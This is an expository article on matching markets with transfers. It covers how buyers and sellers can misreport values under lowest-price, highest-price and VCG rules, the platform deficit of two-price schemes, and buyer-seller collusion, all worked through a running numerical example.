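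They also proved the stronger result that if several buyers coordinate their lies, at least one of them does no better than if they had all reported honestly. This holds whichever outcome the platform selects from those that are stable for the false reports.

The proof uses the structure of the core instead of total values. Suppose some buyers lie and every one of them does better than in the buyer-optimal outcome under truthful reports. A winner is any buyer who does better, whether or not they lied.

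1. *Each winner's new seller is worse off than in the honest outcome.* If the seller did at least as well, the two could have done better together in the honest outcome, which would not have been stable.
2. *Not every buyer is a winner.* If all buyers won, they would all have partners, and all their sellers would have lost something. But if every buyer had a partner in the honest outcome, at least one of the sellers would already be getting no more than he or she would get without a trade. Otherwise, all the buyers could have paid slightly less, and the outcome would not have been the best stable one for them. That seller would not accept a further loss.
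3. *Some buyer who is not a winner wants to trade with a winner's new seller, who also wants to trade with that buyer.* A winner may have taken a seller who previously traded with a buyer outside the group of winners. This seller is worse off than before and the old partner is no better off, so both would gain by returning to each other. If instead the winners have kept the same sellers among themselves, those sellers are all getting less than before. In the honest outcome, some buyer outside the group was just willing to switch to one of them, since otherwise the group's prices could have been lower. Now that this seller accepts less, the outside buyer wants to switch.
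4. *This contradicts the stability of the new outcome.* The outside buyer is not a winner and therefore did not lie, and the sellers reported honestly too. The pair could do better according to the reports that the platform used, so the platform could not have found the outcome stable.

In the running example, Ann cannot get Carl for less than 3 by lying alone, because Bob has truthfully reported that he would want Carl at a lower price. Ann can pay less if Bob also lies, as he did earlier by understating Carl's value. But Bob gains nothing from this, and the theorem allows lies that help only some of the liars. If buyers could pay each other, Ann could give Bob part of her saving, so Demange and Gale have to exclude such payments.

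They found the result surprising because buyers in housing markets usually try to conceal how much they would pay. In their model, a buyer gains nothing by concealing this or by learning about the other buyers. This depends on the platform committing to the buyer-optimal outcome. In ordinary bargaining, the seller can use the buyer's true value to demand a higher price.

### Finding the lowest prices by auction

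The platform needs every buyer's value for every seller to use the formula for the lowest price. An auction can find the same prices with less information. Crawford and Knoer (1981), in *Job Matching with Heterogeneous Firms and Workers*, studied a labour market in which one side makes offers and adjusts them when the other side rejects them. They showed that this process leads to the equilibrium that the offering side likes best, as deferred acceptance does without money.

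The lecture notes *The Assignment Game* describe a version for buyers and sellers in which money comes in whole units. Each buyer proposes to a favourite seller at the current price, and each seller holds a proposal with the highest price and rejects the rest. A rejected buyer's price for that seller then rises by one unit, and the buyer proposes again. The result is stable up to the size of the unit, so a smaller unit makes it more accurate but the process takes longer. For example, three identical buyers competing for two identical goods bid up both prices one unit at a time until buyers have almost nothing left to gain.

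*Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986) describes two auctions, one that approximates the lowest equilibrium prices and one that reaches them exactly. The exact auction starts with every seller charging cost. At each step, buyers name all their favourite options at the current prices. A set of sellers is overdemanded if the number of buyers whose favourites are all in the set exceeds the number of sellers in it. While such a set exists, the auctioneer picks one that contains no smaller overdemanded set and raises the prices of all its members together.

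The running example needs a single increase:

| Price of Carl | Price of Dora | Ann's payoff from Carl or Dora | Bob's payoff from Carl or Dora | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 or 6 | 6 or 5 | Both buyers want only Carl |
| 3 | 1 | 7 or 6 | 5 or 5 | Ann wants Carl, Bob accepts either |

When Carl's price is 2 and Dora's is 1, Ann and Bob both want only Carl, so the auctioneer raises Carl's price. When it reaches 3, Bob is equally happy to buy from Dora. No set of sellers is now overdemanded, so the auction ends with Ann buying from Carl at 3 and Bob from Dora at 1. Ann only had to say that she prefers Carl at both price lists. The auctioneer learns that she values Carl at least 2 more than Dora, but not that she values them at 10 and 7.

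Suppose the auctioneer is about to push some prices above their lowest equilibrium level for the first time. Let T be the overdemanded set whose prices are rising, and let U be the sellers in T whose prices have already reached that level. The other sellers in T are not overdemanded on their own, so among the buyers who want only sellers in T, more want someone in U than there are sellers in U. At the lowest equilibrium prices, the sellers in U charge the same as now, the other sellers in T charge more, and nobody charges less. These buyers would then want only sellers in U, who could not serve them all. That is impossible in equilibrium, so the auction never raises a price above its lowest equilibrium level.

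The argument fails if the auctioneer can choose any overdemanded set. Suppose three buyers want only Carl. The set of both sellers is also overdemanded, with three buyers for two sellers, although nobody wants Dora. If the auctioneer raised both prices, Dora might end up without a buyer at a price above her cost, which is not an equilibrium. *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model* (Murota and Shioura, 2026) reviews later auctions that avoid this problem with a more flexible condition. The auctioneer may raise the prices of any set of sellers in which every subgroup has more interested buyers than members, counting only buyers who want nobody outside the set. Always choosing the largest such set takes the fewest rounds and is easier to compute than choosing a smallest overdemanded set.

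The guarantee that honesty is best is slightly weaker in an auction than with sealed reports. Brown University's *The CK Auction* (2025), which presents the auction of Knoer and Crawford, aims for an ascending auction that is ex post incentive compatible, meaning that honest bidding is best for each buyer whatever the others' values are, as long as the others also bid honestly. The others' honesty matters because buyers see one another's bids and can react to them. If Bob planned to bid wildly for Carl whenever Ann named Carl in the first round, Ann might do better by hiding her preference at first. *Multi-object Auction Design Beyond Quasi-linearity* (Zhou and Serizawa, 2021) notes that if payoffs are linear in money, the exact auction, the approximate auction and sealed VCG reports all identify the lowest-price equilibrium.

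### How nearly unique the lowest-price rule is

Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that, if payoffs are linear in money, every truthful rule that always maximises total value must charge each agent the VCG payment, plus or minus an amount that does not depend on the agent's own report. A platform might want to raise more money by making this amount positive, but a buyer whose values are too low to win anything would then be worse off than if he or she had stayed away. If the amount were negative, the platform would be paying a losing bidder. To avoid both, the platform must charge exactly the VCG payments.

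Morimoto and Serizawa extended this result to buyers whose payoffs are not linear in money. They assume that there are more buyers than goods, that each buyer wants at most one good, and that the seller cares only about revenue. The lowest-price rule is then the only one that meets four requirements. If any one of them is dropped, another rule becomes possible:

| Requirement | Meaning | A rule that fails only this requirement |
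|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No buyer can gain by misreporting | Charge the highest equilibrium prices |
| Efficiency | Nobody can do better unless a buyer does worse or revenue falls | Sell nothing and charge nothing |
| Voluntary participation | No buyer does worse than by getting nothing and paying nothing | Charge the lowest equilibrium prices plus a fixed entry fee |
| No subsidy for losers | The platform gives no money to buyers who get nothing | Charge the lowest equilibrium prices and pay every buyer a fixed sum |

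Morimoto and Serizawa show that VCG payments are neither truthful nor efficient in this setting if a buyer's value for a good is taken to be the most that he or she would pay for it starting with nothing. Carl's lowest price is the price at which Bob, who is already paying for Dora, would switch to him. If Bob's payoff is not linear in money, this price depends on what he pays Dora, and values measured from nothing do not reflect that payment. An ascending auction does take it into account because buyers compare goods at the current prices. Morimoto and Serizawa therefore see their theorem as support for the simultaneous ascending auctions that many governments use, in which no sale is final until bidding has stopped on all the goods.

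They could not settle whether the theorem also holds when there are at least as many goods as buyers, as in the running example. They also left open whether truthfulness and efficiency alone require a platform to charge the lowest prices with fixed entry fees or subsidies.

Efficiency is hard to check from outside because it depends on the buyers' true preferences. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) replaces it with two weaker requirements. Equal treatment of equals requires that two buyers with identical preferences end up equally well off, and no wastage requires that the platform sell every good. The lowest-price rule is again the only one that satisfies both along with truthfulness, voluntary participation and a ban on paying any buyer. A platform that meets all five conditions is therefore also efficient.

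Equal treatment excludes, for example, a rule that lets one favoured buyer take any good for free and then sells the rest at the lowest equilibrium prices. This rule is truthful, and the favoured buyer never pays too much, but another buyer with the same preferences may have to pay. Kazumura and colleagues point out that American bidders have sued auctioneers over discriminatory rules, whereas an inefficient auction usually has no legal consequences. The requirement that the platform sell everything excludes reserve prices, the minimum prices below which a seller refuses to sell. Kazumura and colleagues defend the requirement by noting that governments often resell goods that reserve prices have left unsold.

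Their theorem applies only if buyers may have any preferences that satisfy a few basic conditions. Other rules also meet all five requirements if payoffs are always linear in money or if all the goods are identical, because a rule that has to work for fewer kinds of preferences has fewer kinds of lies to deter. The result therefore suits a seller who knows little about how bidders finance their payments. A seller who is confident that payments are too small to change how much bidders value money has more rules to choose from.

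Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, studies rules under which no single buyer can gain by lying and no two buyers can both gain by lying together. Payoffs are linear in money, and the rules must make each buyer's payoff independent of his or her identity and continuous in the reported preferences. Every such rule must act as if it posted one price list and gave each buyer a favourite option from it. Although the paper does not assume efficiency, no reallocation of the goods the rule hands out could raise the total value. The rule may still hold goods back or charge buyers who get nothing, so its outcome need not be stable.

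## Why can no single set of prices make both sides truthful?

At the lowest equilibrium prices, Ann and Bob have no reason to lie, but Carl does, because Ann would pay more than his price of 3. Suppose Carl reports a cost of 8 instead of 2 and everyone else is honest. Pairing Ann with Carl now appears to create only 2, but with the 5 from Bob and Dora, the total is still 7. The best alternative, in which Ann buys from Dora, creates 6. Ann therefore still buys from Carl, but the platform cannot set his price below his reported cost, so his price rises from 3 to 8 and his payoff from 1 to 6.

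Dora also gains. When Carl charges 8, Ann would leave him if Dora charged less than 5, so Dora's lowest equilibrium price rises from 1 to 5.

| Carl's reported cost | Carl's price | Dora's price | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Carl's payoff | Dora's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 8.99 | 8.99 | 5.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 6.99 | 4.99 |
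| 9.50 | no sale | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If Carl reports a cost just under 9, both sellers get almost their highest equilibrium prices, 9 and 6, even though Dora reports honestly. He has to stay below 9 because at exactly 9 the platform could just as well match Ann with Dora, and above 9 he loses the sale.

### Prices in between

Choosing prices between the two extremes still leaves an incentive to misreport. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor prove in *On the Manipulability of Competitive Equilibrium Rules in Many-to-Many Buyer-Seller Markets* (2017) that under any rule that always picks a competitive equilibrium, an agent who gets less than their best equilibrium payoff can gain by misreporting when the others are honest.

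The proof for sellers generalises what Carl did. Suppose a seller's price is below his highest equilibrium price, and he reports a cost between the two.

1. The highest equilibrium prices are still an equilibrium for the false report. Buyers care only about prices, which have not changed, and the seller's price still covers the cost he reported.
2. At those prices the seller appears to make a gain. Demange and Gale had shown that an agent who gains in one stable outcome has a partner in every stable outcome, so the seller finds a buyer whichever equilibrium the rule picks.
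3. His price is at least the cost he reported, which is more than he would have got by being honest.

A buyer can do the same by understating her values, as Ann did when she claimed that Carl was worth 3.1 to her.

Ann gets her best payoff, 7, only when Carl's price is 3, and Carl gets his best payoff, also 7, only when his price is 9. So at any stable price, at least one of them has a reason to lie. The same is true in any market with more than one list of equilibrium prices, because the list that is best for one side then differs from the list that is best for the other.

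Economists had long believed, based on examples, that no single set of prices could make both sides truthful. In 1990 Roth and Sotomayor described a market with one seller and several buyers in which someone can manipulate any equilibrium rule. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor call the general claim a "folk theorem" that nobody had proved, although Demange had already proved a closely related result in her work on coalitions.

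The exception is a market with only one list of equilibrium prices, where everyone gets his or her best equilibrium payoff. Suppose Carl is the only seller, and Ann and Bob both value his service at 10. The price must be 10, and nobody can gain by lying. But if Ann's value rises to 10.10, any price from 10 to 10.10 is stable, and the two sides' interests conflict again. A single price list requires a tie between two best matchings, and almost any small change in someone's value breaks the tie. Atay, Núñez and Solymosi (2024), in *A many-to-one job market*, likewise note that the core contains infinitely many payoff divisions except when the numbers happen to coincide.

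Agents can gain less by lying in markets that come close to the exception. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor show that an agent who trades a single good cannot get more than their best equilibrium payoff by lying, so the most they can gain is the difference between that payoff and the one the rule already gives them. In Böhm-Bawerk's horse market, every equilibrium price lies between $21 and $21.50, so no trader can gain more than 50 cents. Carl can gain almost 6 because his stable prices span a much wider range.

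Solymosi studied how much an agent can gain by lying when prices are halfway between the lowest and the highest, which in the running example means 6 for Carl and 3.5 for Dora. He proved that an agent who misstates a cost, or understates all values by the same amount, gains at most half the size of the misstatement. If Carl reports a cost of 8, which is 6 too high, his halfway price rises to 8.5 and he gains 2.5. The limit grows with the misstatement, so Carl can still push his price to almost 9 by reporting 8.99.

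### What sellers do under the lowest-price rule

The general theorem assumes that only one person lies. Demange and Gale asked what happens if the platform charges the lowest equilibrium prices, buyers report truthfully because that is best for them, and all the sellers report strategically. They assumed that the sellers know everything about the market and can talk to one another.

The highest equilibrium prices are then the outcome of a strong Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only his or her own report. In a strong one, no group can change its reports together so that every member gains. The sellers reach this outcome if each reports his or her highest equilibrium price as a cost. When Carl reports 9 and Dora 6, the only equilibrium prices are 9 and 6, so the lowest-price rule has to choose them. (The platform must break the ties in favour of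 the original matching, or the sellers must report slightly less.)

To see why no group of sellers can do better, suppose the sellers' costs were 9 and 6. Their reports would then be honest, and 9 and 6 would be the best stable prices for them. The theorem on coordinated lies applies to sellers as well as buyers, so at least one member of any group that changed its reports would gain nothing.

There could still be other equilibria with lower prices. Demange and Gale ruled them out on the assumption that no seller reports less than his or her true cost. The argument is simplest if the sellers who find no buyer are honest:

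1. In equilibrium, no seller's price can be lower than the highest price that is stable for the reports. Otherwise, the seller would report a higher cost, as Carl did.
2. If some sellers' reported costs rise, the highest equilibrium prices never fall. The prices are therefore at least as high as the highest equilibrium prices for the true costs.
3. The prices are also stable for the true costs, so they cannot be higher than that either.

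A seller never gains by reporting less than the true cost, and may be forced to sell at a loss. But if a seller does so anyway, the result can fail. Demange and Gale give an example with one buyer, who values two goods at 2 and 1, and two sellers who each have a cost of 1. The first seller could get a price of 2. If the second reports a cost of zero, the first seller's price stays at 1, because the first would lose the buyer by reporting any cost above 1. The second seller sells nothing and loses nothing, so neither seller has a reason to change their report.

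The lowest-price rule thus protects buyers from other buyers who know their preferences, but not from sellers who know them. Demange and Gale advise workers in a labour market with such a rule to tell the referee their true preferences but hide them from the firms, which could use them to get the outcome best for firms. A platform that uses the rule should therefore keep the buyers' reports confidential, at least until the sellers have committed to theirs.

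### What happens when buyers are strategic too

In a 2016 paper, Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor model a market where both sides can lie. The sellers first report their costs. The buyers see these reports and then report their values, and the platform applies a competitive equilibrium rule that everyone knows in advance.

We can solve this game by starting with the buyers. Once the costs are fixed, the buyers can obtain the lowest equilibrium prices under any such rule, even one that always picks the highest. To do this, each buyer subtracts the payoff she would get at the lowest prices from all her values and reports the results. If the sellers have been honest, Ann subtracts 7 and reports 3 for Carl and 0 for Dora, while Bob subtracts 5 and reports 3 for Carl and 1 for Dora. The only equilibrium prices for these reports are 3 for Carl and 1 for Dora. Because Ann and Bob report the same value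 for Carl, matchings can tie, so the game lets buyers say which tied matching they prefer.

The buyers may also settle on slightly worse prices. Unless the rule picks the lowest prices anyway, Carl's price can be anything from 3 to 4 while Dora's is 1. For instance, if both buyers claim that Carl is worth 4, Ann cannot lower his price alone because Bob has also offered 4. Bob gains nothing by lowering his claim.

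The sellers report first and take all this into account. If Carl reports 9 and Dora 6, the buyers cannot get prices below 9 and 6. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor prove that these reports, followed by the buyers' best responses, are a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that everyone's plan is optimal at every stage. Sellers get their highest equilibrium prices whatever competitive rule the platform uses.

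They also show that, for rules that do not already pick the lowest prices, this is the only subgame perfect outcome if no seller reports less than the true cost and every seller who finds no buyer reports it exactly. The second condition matters because an unsuccessful seller can raise other sellers' prices without losing anything. In one of their examples, a buyer could gain 0.5 by buying from a seller whom nobody else wants, so her actual seller can charge at most 4.5. If the unwanted seller claims a cost of 0.5, the buyer loses this alternative and her price rises to 5, more than any equilibrium of the true market allows.

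### The matching survives, but the division changes

In all of these equilibria, Ann still buys from Carl and Bob from Dora, and the total surplus is still 13. Strategic reporting changes only how the four split it. Under the lowest-price rule, it raises the sellers' share from 1 to 12. A platform that cares only about total surplus could tolerate this, but one that chose the lowest prices to help buyers would end up helping sellers instead.

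This result depends heavily on what the sellers know. To find the right lie, Carl has to know how much more Ann values buying from him than from Dora, and how much Bob would pay Dora. If he overestimates Ann's value for buying from him by 0.5 and reports 9.50, Ann buys from Dora, Bob buys nothing, and the total surplus falls from 13 to 6. Sellers who have to guess may also exaggerate less, since they risk losing the sale. The theorems therefore show that lying by well-informed sellers doesn't harm the matching, but we can learn little from them about lying under uncertainty.

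### Which agents can be truthful together

In the assignment game, a stable rule can make truthful reporting optimal for all the buyers or all the sellers, but not for everyone at once. Demange studied how many agents a stable rule can do this for in a wider class of games, where only certain groups of agents can form. In the assignment game these groups are single agents and buyer-seller pairs, but they could also be teams of people connected in a network. Members of a group can pay each other, but no money passes between groups.

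The conflict carries over to these games. No stable rule is truthful for everyone unless all stable outcomes give the same payoffs, because an agent who could do better in another stable outcome can gain by overstating the value of remaining alone. Carl would do this by overstating his cost, and Ann by understating both her values by the same amount.

Demange then considers only collections of groups that guarantee a stable outcome whatever the agents' preferences. A stable rule is truthful for several agents at once exactly when it always gives each of them what he or she adds to the total surplus. Whether this is possible depends on whether the agents are substitutes, meaning that neither adds more to a group when the other is in it. Ann and Bob are substitutes. Ann adds 8 to a market with only Carl and Dora, but 7 if Bob is there too. Ann and Carl are not substitutes, because Ann adds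 1 to a market with only Bob and Dora, but 7 if Carl is there too.

Demange found a way to tell from the permitted groups alone whether two agents are substitutes for all possible preferences. They are if no chain of permitted groups connects them. The shortest chain is a single group that contains both agents. The next shortest consists of two groups that do not overlap, one with each agent, and a third group that overlaps both but contains neither agent. Longer chains also alternate between groups from two sets, and groups in the same set do not overlap.

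No chain can connect Ann and Bob. A chain from Ann must start with a pair such as Ann and Carl. The next pair must overlap it without including Ann, so it contains Carl and another buyer. The pair after that contains this buyer and another seller, and so on. To reach Bob's pair, the chain would need a linking pair that already includes Bob, which the definition forbids. A chain can connect Ann and Carl because they can form a pair, which is itself a chain.

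The test also applies outside two-sided markets. Suppose a coordinator can form a team with people from either of two branches of an organisation, but no team may include both branch heads. If the network has no loops and every other connected team is possible, the two heads are substitutes. They compete for the coordinator much as Ann and Bob compete for Carl, and a stable rule can be truthful for both.

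A buyer and a seller who could trade with each other never pass the test. In the running example, Ann and Carl each add 7 to the total surplus, so a rule that is truthful for both would have to give them a total of 14. Together they create only 8, and no price between them can supply the missing 6.

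## What does it cost to make both sides truthful?

The platform can supply the missing 6 from its own funds. It charges Ann 3, the lowest equilibrium price for Carl's service, and gives Carl 9, the highest. Bob and Dora can trade on the same terms:

| Trade | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Carl | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Bob and Dora | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The platform pays 11 to secure a surplus of 13. Ann gets 7, Bob 5, Carl 7 and Dora 5. Each amount is the agent's best equilibrium payoff and also what the agent adds to the total surplus, so the rule makes VCG payments to both sides. Vickrey described such a scheme in a 1961 paper, for a public agency running a market in identical goods. Yoon (2001) notes in *The Modified Vickrey Double Auction* that Vickrey spent most of that paper on auctions with a single seller, and that the two-sided version attracted much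 less attention.

Nobody can gain by lying on their own, because buyers face the same price menus as under the lowest-price rule and sellers face the same price menus as under the highest-price rule. If Carl reports a cost of 8 instead of 2, Ann's price still rises from 3 to 8, but Carl receives 9 either way.

The outcome is also stable. Any core payoff gives a buyer and a seller at least the surplus they could create together, and the two-price rule gives each of them their best core payoff. Ann and Dora get 12 in total but could create only 6 by trading privately, and Ann and Carl get 14 but could create only 8. The conflict Roth found between truthfulness and stability in markets without money therefore disappears if someone is willing to cover the gap between the two prices.

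Whether the 11 is worth paying depends on who pays it. A government that cares about the agents' payoffs as much as its own budget can treat it as a transfer, because the total surplus is still 13. For a company it is an expense, to be compared perhaps with the surplus that lying destroys under the lowest-price rule. That loss is zero if the sellers are well informed, but it was 7 when Carl misjudged Ann's value.

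### The deficit and the gaps between prices

The 11 is the sum of two gaps, since Carl's equilibrium prices run from 3 to 9 and Dora's from 1 to 6. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022), in *When Walras meets Vickrey*, proved that this holds whenever each agent owns at most one good, wants at most one, and acts only as a buyer or only as a seller:

*deficit = sum, over all goods traded, of (highest equilibrium price − lowest equilibrium price)*

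The cost therefore depends on how tightly competition limits the range of stable prices. If Ann and Carl are alone, any price from 2 to 10 is stable and the deficit is 8, their entire surplus. If Bob joins them, the stable range shrinks to 8 to 10 and the deficit falls to 2, although the surplus is still 8. Adding Dora then raises the surplus by 5 and the deficit by 9, because with two sellers for two buyers, there is no unserved buyer to keep prices up. In Böhm-Bawerk's market, where five horses change hands and the price can vary by only 50 cents, the platform would lose $2.50. The deficit is zero if there is only one list of equilibrium prices, the exceptional case in which a stable rule is truthful for everyone without a subsidy.

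Yoon's results suggest that large markets in identical goods are cheap to subsidise. He limits the expected gap between the price sellers receive and the price buyers pay, assuming that traders draw their values and costs independently and that no part of the possible range is too unlikely. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers whose values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most 2/101, or about 0.02. At most 100 goods can change hands, so the expected deficit is below 2, while the surplus is about 25. Doubling the number of traders doubles the surplus but hardly changes the limit on the deficit.

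When goods differ, each seller faces less direct competition. For such markets, Delacrétaz and colleagues cite Gretsky, Ostroy and Zame, who argued that someone can still influence prices in most assignment markets with finitely many agents, but nobody can in most markets with a continuum of agents.

### When people buy and sell at the same time

Delacrétaz and colleagues also allow agents to be buyers and sellers at once. In their opening example, Leon owns a rare book and William owns a stamp collection. Neither has any use for a second object.

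| | Value of the book | Value of the stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Leon (owns the book) | 5 | 7 |
| William (owns the stamps) | 3 | 2 |

If Leon and William keep what they have, the total value is 5 + 2 = 7. If they swap, it is 3 + 7 = 10. Leon's presence gives William the book, worth 3 to him, instead of the stamps, worth 2, so Leon receives a VCG payment of 1. William's presence gives Leon 7 instead of 5, so William receives 2. The platform pays 3 in total, which equals the gain from the swap.

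Each trader's VCG payment equals the most he can receive, on net, at any equilibrium prices. Leon agrees to swap if the stamps cost at most 2 more than the book, and William agrees if the book costs at most 1 more than the stamps. Leon's best deal is therefore to sell the book for 1 more than he pays for the stamps, and William's is to sell the stamps for 2 more than he pays for the book.

Each man sells one object and buys the other, so he cares only about the difference between the two equilibrium prices, which can vary by at most 3. The book's price can be anything from 0 to 3 and the stamps' from 0 to 5, so adding the two ranges would give 8 and overstate the cost.

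An agent's net price is what he gets for the good he sells minus what he pays for the good he buys. Delacrétaz and colleagues proved that if everyone owns at most one good and wants at most one, the VCG payment to each agent equals his highest net price across all lists of equilibrium prices. The platform can therefore never make a profit. Under any one of these lists, the net prices add up to zero, because each good's buyer pays what its seller receives. Each agent's highest net price is at least as high as his net price under that list, so the VCG payments to agents add up to zero or more.

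This suggests a simple way to run the scheme. The platform collects the reports, picks a best matching and works out all the equilibrium price lists. Everyone must then trade according to the matching, but each agent chooses which price list applies to their own trade. Ann picks the list with the lowest prices, Carl picks the list with the highest, and the platform pays the difference.

When agents trade several goods, the formula gives only a lower limit on the VCG deficit. Suppose a seller owns two goods that are worth 3 and 2 to him separately but only 4 together, and a buyer values them at 5 and 7. The buyer should get both. The prices must be at least 3 and 2, or the seller would keep one of the goods, and at most 5 and 7, or the buyer would not take both. The gaps between the highest and lowest equilibrium prices therefore add up to 2 + 5 = 7. The VCG deficit is 8, because the seller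 receives the buyer's full value of 12 while the buyer pays only the 4 that the seller gives up. At the lowest equilibrium prices she would pay 5. Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, had already shown that a buyer's VCG payment never exceeds the lowest equilibrium prices of the goods she gets.

The mismatch arises because each equilibrium price applies to a single good and is the same for everyone. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025) proved in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* that the equality holds again if each agent has a personal price for each possible outcome as a whole. In the example, the buyer's price for the two goods together can then be anything from 4 to 12, a gap of 8.

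If no equilibrium prices exist, even the lower limit no longer holds, and the platform may make money. Suppose three people each own one of three identical gloves and value a pair at 9, 6 and 4. The first person should get a second glove. He pays 6, because the second person could have had a pair without him. The other two receive nothing, because either could supply that glove, so the platform keeps the 6.

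### Why no truthful rule is cheaper

To see whether another truthful rule could pay Carl less than 9, suppose it also always chooses the best matching and never leaves anyone worse off for taking part. With the other three reports fixed, any two of Carl's possible reports that lead to the same matching must earn him the same payment, because otherwise he would always send the better-paid one. The rule therefore has one payment for when he sells and another for when he does not.

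The best matching includes Carl if his cost is below 9 and leaves him out if it is above 9. If the platform paid him only 8.50 more for selling than for not selling, he would overstate a cost of 8.80 to avoid the sale. If it paid him 9.50 more, he would understate a cost of 9.20 to get the sale. So the difference in payment must be exactly 9 for him to report truthfully. The platform cannot charge Carl when he doesn't sell, because he would then stay away, so it must pay him at least 9 when he does.

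Similar steps limit what Ann pays. Suppose she wants only Carl. The best matching then matches her with Carl if she values him at more than 3, so she must pay exactly 3 more if she buys than if she does not, and she cannot owe anything if she does not buy. The real Ann gets the same matching and must pay the same price, so she pays at most 3. In the same way, Dora must receive at least 6 and Bob can pay at most 1. Every rule with these properties costs the platform at least 11.

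Holmström's theorem that efficient truthful rules must use VCG payments covers the general case. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) assumes that a smooth path of possible valuations connects any two valuations an agent might have. Honesty maximizes total surplus, so a slight lie barely reduces it, and under VCG payments the agent loses almost nothing. If a rule added an extra payment that rose or fell along the path, the agent could gain from a slight lie in the direction that raised the payment, so the extra payment must be constant. Holmström considered this a negative result, because VCG payments need not add up to zero and he had found no better alternative.

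Delacrétaz and colleagues use two assumptions to conclude that VCG payments are the cheapest. First, the set of possible valuations is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible, so Holmström's theorem applies. Second, whatever the others report, each agent might have preferences that make it best for him or her not to trade. In the running example, this is true of a Carl whose cost is above 9 and an Ann who values Carl at less than 3. Such agents limit how much the platform can take from everybody else.

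A platform that can rule out some preferences may pay less. If Carl's cost could only be 2 or 20, a payment of 5 would keep him honest, because he would sell at a cost of 2 but not at 20. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example with two goods, A and B. The auctioneer knows that one bidder wants only one of the goods and values it at 4 or more, but does not know which. The other bidders offer 1 for A and 3 for B. If this bidder wants A, the VCG payment is 1. A flat price of 4 for either good is just as truthful and efficient, since this bidder would buy the good they want at that price in any case.

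Knowing a minimum value can reduce the deficit even without such a break in the possible values. Suppose the platform is certain that Ann values Carl at 6 or more. It can then measure what she adds against a market where she has the lowest values it considers possible, 6 for Carl and 0 for Dora, instead of a market without her. The market is worth 9 with those values and 6 without Ann, so her price rises by 3, from 3 to 6, and the deficit falls from 11 to 8. Prasad and colleagues report that when the possible valuations are connected, no efficient, truthful and voluntary rule can raise more money. But if the platform is wrong and Ann values Carl at only 5, she will refuse to pay 6, and the trade is lost.

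Sometimes there is no deficit. If Ann and Carl were the only agents, and her value always exceeded 6 while his cost never exceeded 4, they would always trade at a fixed price of 5, and neither could gain by lying. Yenmez (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Market Design with an Application to Matching with Wages*, extended this idea to labour markets with many firms and workers. If every firm and worker would gain from matching at some wage, whatever their private information, then an efficient, truthful and voluntary rule without a deficit exists, though it need not be stable. Yenmez also proved that with more than two agents and a rich enough set of possible preferences, no truthful and stable rule can avoid a deficit in every case. Platforms that cannot cover a deficit have to give up something else, usually part of the surplus. Tatur (2005), in *On the Trade off Between Deficit and Inefficiency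 and the Double Auction*, measured this trade-off for large markets.

### Collusion between a buyer and a seller

A truthful mechanism protects the platform only against people who lie alone. Suppose Ann claims that Carl is worth 20 to her instead of 10. Her own price does not depend on her report, so she still pays 3. But Carl now appears to add 10 more to the total surplus, so he receives 19 instead of 9 and his payoff rises from 7 to 17. If he gives Ann half of the extra 10, both are better off.

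| Ann's reported value for Carl | Ann pays | Carl receives | Platform pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 20 | 3 | 19 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 999 | 1,001 |

Ann loses nothing by lying, since she would have bought from Carl anyway, and the lie can be as large as she likes. Demange and Gale's theorem on coordinated lies doesn't apply, because it covers only lies by members of one side who cannot pay each other. Ann and Carl are on opposite sides and are about to trade, so even if the platform bans side payments, Carl could reward Ann with extra service.

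With one price for each trade, the same lie would be pointless because Ann and Carl would have a total of 8 to share at any price. The two-price rule brings in outside money, and a false report can increase the amount.

Bob could also collude with Carl. If he reports 20 for Carl and Ann is honest, the platform pairs Bob with Carl and Ann with Dora. Bob pays 4 and is 1 worse off than if he had bought from Dora, but Carl receives 20 and can compensate him. The true surplus falls from 13 to 12, so collusion can make the matching less efficient as well as harm the budget.

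No choice of payments solves this problem. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) studies groups deciding whether to carry out a public project. In one example, the project is worth −3 to one person and 1 to each of two others, so it should not go ahead. If the two supporters each claim that it is worth 3 to them, it goes ahead and neither of them pays anything. Green and Laffont proved that, for any given group size, no efficient, truthful rule can also stop groups of that size from gaining by lying together. But they found that small groups have little to gain in a large population, where a few reports seldom decide the outcome. A large market gives less protection if buyers care which seller they get, because Ann can exaggerate her value for Carl alone and nobody else's report contradicts her.

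Collusion is less of a risk when goods are identical. A buyer in the horse market reports one value for any horse, so she cannot single out a friend, and the price that sellers receive cannot exceed the $21.50 at which a sixth seller would enter. A buyer who already trades cannot raise the sellers' price by bidding more. Real markets can fall between these cases. In *Evaluation of a Truthful Revelation Auction in the Context of Energy Markets*, Hobbs, Rothkopf and colleagues (2000) considered VCG payments for both suppliers and consumers of electricity and gas pipeline capacity. They warned that the auction might run short of money and that suppliers and consumers could manipulate it by cooperating.

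If the platform knew who was colluding, it could treat each group as a single agent, as Green and Laffont point out. Ann and Carl together add 13 − 5 = 8 to the market, which is the surplus they create, so the platform would owe them no subsidy and an inflated report would gain them nothing. Identifying colluders is harder. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) explores this approach for auctions of identical goods, using a classifier to guess which bidders are working together. In that setting, mistaking an honest bidder for a colluder does more damage than missing a real colluder.

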